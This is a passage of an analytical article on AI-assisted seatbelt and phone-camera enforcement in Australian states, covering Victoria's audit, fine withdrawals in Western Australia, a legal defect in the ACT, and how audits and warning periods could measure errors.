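They would have to draw the sample before the system deleted the images. Victoria requires images that the AI rejects to be deleted within 24 hours, but allows the department and Jenoptik to keep images for up to six months for monitoring. The department retrieves images from cameras to check the AI's accuracy, though the Victorian Auditor-General's Office does not report the miss rate. The office found that the department had kept some of these images beyond six months. Jenoptik's backup system had also been archiving images for seven years. Jenoptik fixed this in February 2026. Six months is enough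 time for 83 hours of checking, so the state can measure the AI's misses without breaking its privacy rules.

A state could use the same sample to test its reviewers. It could mix some of the cleared photographs with the flagged ones, without marking which were which, and count how often reviewers reported an offence that senior officers could not see.

States are hard to compare without knowing what share of offences their cameras miss. The NSW Government's *Buckle up* reports that cameras checked 140 million vehicles in the first 12 months of seatbelt enforcement. Xinhua's *Seatbelt fines issued in Australian state surge by over 2,000 pct* (2026), which covers a report by the motoring organisation NRMA, gives 126,728 camera-detected seatbelt fines in 2024–25. If the two periods match, New South Wales issued about 0.9 seatbelt fines per 1,000 vehicles checked. Victoria issued about 3.3.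 Victorians may wear seatbelts less often, Victoria may choose worse roads for its cameras, or the software in New South Wales may miss more offences. The New South Wales government's claim that over 99% of drivers and passengers were "doing the right thing" also depends on how many offences the cameras miss, since they count only those they detect.

### Victoria's audit

Victoria's cameras photographed 31.4 million vehicles between July 2023 and September 2025, and police issued 188,493 fines. For every 1,000 vehicles, the AI flagged 147 images for human review, staff at the contractor Jenoptik passed seven to the police, and the police issued six fines. The contractor's reviewers therefore rejected about 95% of the images the AI flagged, as in Queensland.

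Jenoptik's staff first check whether the image may show an offence. A team leader then confirms that the camera session was valid, for example that the camera was in the right place. Two people verify the image independently, and a team leader settles any disagreement. If the staff or the team leader can't tell whether the image shows an offence, the police decide, and Jenoptik uses their decisions to improve its procedures. The auditors concluded that this process reduces the risk of incorrect fines, and added that the police have a reason to be careful because they bear the cost of court cases. These findings are good grounds for confidence in the design, but the audit does not estimate how many fines are wrong.

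It was more critical of the department's records. The department approved a change to the AI in March 2024, and Jenoptik tried it on two cameras. The department has no record of what happened after May 2024, so it could not be certain which version was running between then and December 2025, when it approved a new one. An individual fine depends on the photograph, so it may be sound whichever version flagged it. The missing records are a bigger problem for statistics about the programme. According to the government, the share of road users breaking the phone and seatbelt rules fell from 0.69% in mid-2023 to 0.47% two years later. If the software changed in between, part of that drop could be due to a change in what the software detects.

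Even if the measured drop is real, it is about a third, while the original plan was based on the offence rate halving roughly every year. In the state's surveys, drivers did not report using their phones less. The department collected no data before the programme on crashes linked to phones or seatbelts, so it cannot tell whether the cameras have prevented any such crashes.

The department also measures Jenoptik against 21 targets, including how accurately the cameras, AI and staff identify offences. For some targets, the department relies on Jenoptik's own figures without verifying them. It accepted the auditors' recommendation for independent checks.

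The police's choice of camera sites also affects which drivers the cameras can catch. They justified 90% of the sites by a history of crashes linked to phones or seatbelts. But 15 of the 33 sites the auditors sampled had no crash records attached, and the available crash data often do not show whether a phone or a seatbelt was involved.

### Challenges in Western Australia

Western Australia began fining drivers with these cameras on 8 October 2025. 4x4 Australia gives the fullest early figures, and WhichCar gives later totals, from September 2026. The state's safety-camera page has no figures on challenges.

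| Seatbelt fines | 8 October 2025 to 17 April 2026 | October 2025 to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Issued | Over 53,000 | Over 81,000 |
| Challenged | 3,381 | Not reported |
| Withdrawn | 2,043 | About 5,700 |
| Withdrawn, as a share of challenges | 60.4% | Unknown |
| Withdrawn, as a share of fines | 3.9% | 7% |

Some reports round the April withdrawals to 2,000, which gives 59% and 3.8%.

ABC's *'Outrageous Mess'* (2026) reports that the road safety minister defended the programme by pointing out that 96% of the fines stood, while critics pointed to how many appeals succeeded. The minister's defence assumes that every unchallenged fine was correct, but drivers challenged only 6.4% of the fines. The share of fines that the state should have withdrawn could be anywhere from 3.9% to 97.5%, by the formulas for reversal rates. It would be at most 60% if drivers with a good case were at least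 as likely to challenge as drivers without one.

The 96% was also out of date by September. Between April and September, the number of fines rose by about half, while the number of withdrawals nearly tripled. Many of the new withdrawals probably concerned older fines, because drivers need time to challenge and the department had told them to expect to wait up to 20 business days. The department could avoid mixing older and newer fines by following all the fines issued in one month until every challenge to them is closed.

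### Why the state withdrew fines

Suppose Mira is driving with her ten-year-old son in the front passenger seat. He slips the shoulder strap under his arm, and a camera photographs them two seconds later. The AI flags the strap, two reviewers see it under his arm, and Mira receives an A$550 fine. The AI and the reviewers are right about the strap's position, but the photograph doesn't show when he moved it or whether Mira had noticed.

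Such disputes appear to be common. Particle.news' *WA's AI Road Cameras Fuel Seatbelt Fine Backlash, Prompting Review* cites officials as saying that about 80% of detections involve belts worn incorrectly. Julie Freeman, the opposition's road safety spokeswoman, writes in *AI Camera Fines Dropped* (2026) that a significant number of the withdrawn fines involved passengers, including children and people with disabilities. In September, WhichCar reported that police had dropped hundreds of cases because they had trouble proving that drivers knew about their passengers' belts. Police commissioner Col Blanch said there was "no reasonable prospect" of conviction in such cases, but warned that drivers could not simply make up a story.

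The state also withdrew some fines at its discretion. Premier Roger Cook said in 9News' *Millions of dollars in AI camera fines wiped* that people were often penalised up to three times before they knew about the first fine. Particle.news reports that officials agreed to withdraw some of these repeat fines. The fines in its count averaged four demerit points each, so three would add about 12 points before the driver had a chance to change anything. Some parents lost their licences after passengers moved their straps.

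Misread photographs may account for other withdrawals, but the government has not published a breakdown. In September, Freeman asked the police minister how many fines the state had withdrawn after drivers went to court, and what was wrong with the evidence. She says he replied that the question was too complex to answer. If most of the withdrawals were made for reasons of proof or discretion, the 60% reversal rate mainly reflects how the state applies its seatbelt law, and better software would barely change it.

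More reviewers wouldn't help Mira either, since they would all see the same photograph. The state's road safety commissioner, Adrian Warner, told ABC News that drivers used to be able to explain themselves at the roadside to a police officer, who had discretion. With the cameras, a driver who wants to explain must challenge the fine. The department could restore some of that opportunity by asking for the driver's account before issuing a fine for a passenger's seatbelt. The NRMA has proposed that New South Wales let drivers nominate adult passengers to receive the fine, but that would not help a driver whose passenger is a ten-year-old child.

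Auditors who only looked at the photographs again would confirm Mira's fine, so an audit of the unchallenged fines would need to phone a random sample of drivers and have a prosecutor judge which cases would hold up. If 5% of the 49,600 unchallenged fines would not hold up, the state should have withdrawn about 8.5% of all the fines it issued by April, more than twice the share it did withdraw. Some of those drivers have already paid, and Freeman asks what the government will say to them.

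The problem could be bigger in New South Wales. There, 88% of the camera fines were for belts worn incorrectly, and nearly two-thirds of those, roughly 70,000 in 2024–25, went to drivers because of their passengers. Whether those drivers would win with the same argument depends on what New South Wales law requires the prosecution to prove.

### An error that no photograph could reveal

In the Australian Capital Territory, around Canberra, about 13,000 seatbelt fines came into doubt in 2026 for a different reason. The legal document authorising the cameras covered phone offences but did not mention seatbelts. The cameras began detecting seatbelt offences in November 2025, but nobody noticed the omission until about September 2026. According to WhichCar, the agency stopped issuing the fines, had the document corrected and then resumed issuing them.

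Josh Rynehart, the head of the agency, said the question was whether courts could admit the evidence, not whether it was correct. He also said drivers had contested 20 of the seatbelt offences in court and lost every time. Yet a legal defect may affect all 13,000 fines. The agency considers the matter settled for the roughly 6,500 drivers who have already paid. The others can request a withdrawal or dispute the fine, so the outcome may depend on whether a driver had already paid.

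### Events since September 2026

Western Australia has continued to expand the programme despite the withdrawals. In late November, Cedar News' *AI traffic cameras fine 300,000 WA drivers in first year* (2026) reported that the government had fined 300,000 drivers in 12 months and claimed the cameras were making roads safer. That figure is much higher than the number of seatbelt fines, probably because the cameras also detect speeding and phone use. Four more fixed cameras were due to begin issuing fines on 1 December. In 6PR's *‘Robodebt on wheels’* (2026), a campaign called the Seatbelt Advocacy Group condemned the cameras and compared them to Robodebt.

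A photograph of a strap under an arm is far better evidence than an averaged income, so the comparison is partly unfair. It fits better where an offence depends on something the photograph can't show. A state that fines Mira on the photograph alone has no evidence of what she knew, which was also the problem with Michigan's fraud findings.

### Warnings before fines

Several states sent warnings before they began issuing fines. Victoria sent advisory letters for three months from 31 March 2023. Western Australia sent caution notices for eight months until 7 October 2025, as announced in the WA Government's *Live now. Fines and demerit points apply for offences detected*. When the state installed new cameras on the Mitchell Freeway in Perth, it sent cautions for phone and seatbelt offences for six months from 1 June 2026, but fined speeding drivers from the first day. New South Wales (in 2019)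 and Queensland (in 2021) each sent warnings for about three months when they introduced phone cameras.

A warning period is mainly meant to let drivers change their behaviour before they face a penalty, but it is hard to tell how well this worked. According to a WhichCar headline, Western Australia's trial detected 380,000 offences. If that covers the full eight months, it is about 47,500 a month, compared with 25,000 drivers fined a month in the following year. Drivers may have improved, but this compares detections with fines, and the state had added cameras in the meantime. Victoria had planned to use early offence rates as a baseline, but its new plan for measuring benefits will not have baseline data until an evaluation finishes.

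A warning period differs from an advisory pilot, although both run the AI on real cases before full enforcement. A warning period removes the penalty and may leave the officers' decisions untested. Drivers have little reason to contest a caution, so reviewers hear about few of their mistakes, and no prosecutor has to prove a case. The agency may also check cautions less carefully than fines. Even if its reviewers follow the full procedure, the agency still needs reference decisions to measure their accuracy.

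Western Australia could have used its eight months to find both problems that later led to withdrawals. It could have counted the vehicles that its cameras detected again before the first caution arrived, to learn how many drivers would receive several fines at once. It could also have given prosecutors 200 random cautions for passengers' seatbelts, along with the drivers' explanations, and asked how many they could prove in court. If they could prove only half, the state would have had time to change its procedure before fining anyone.
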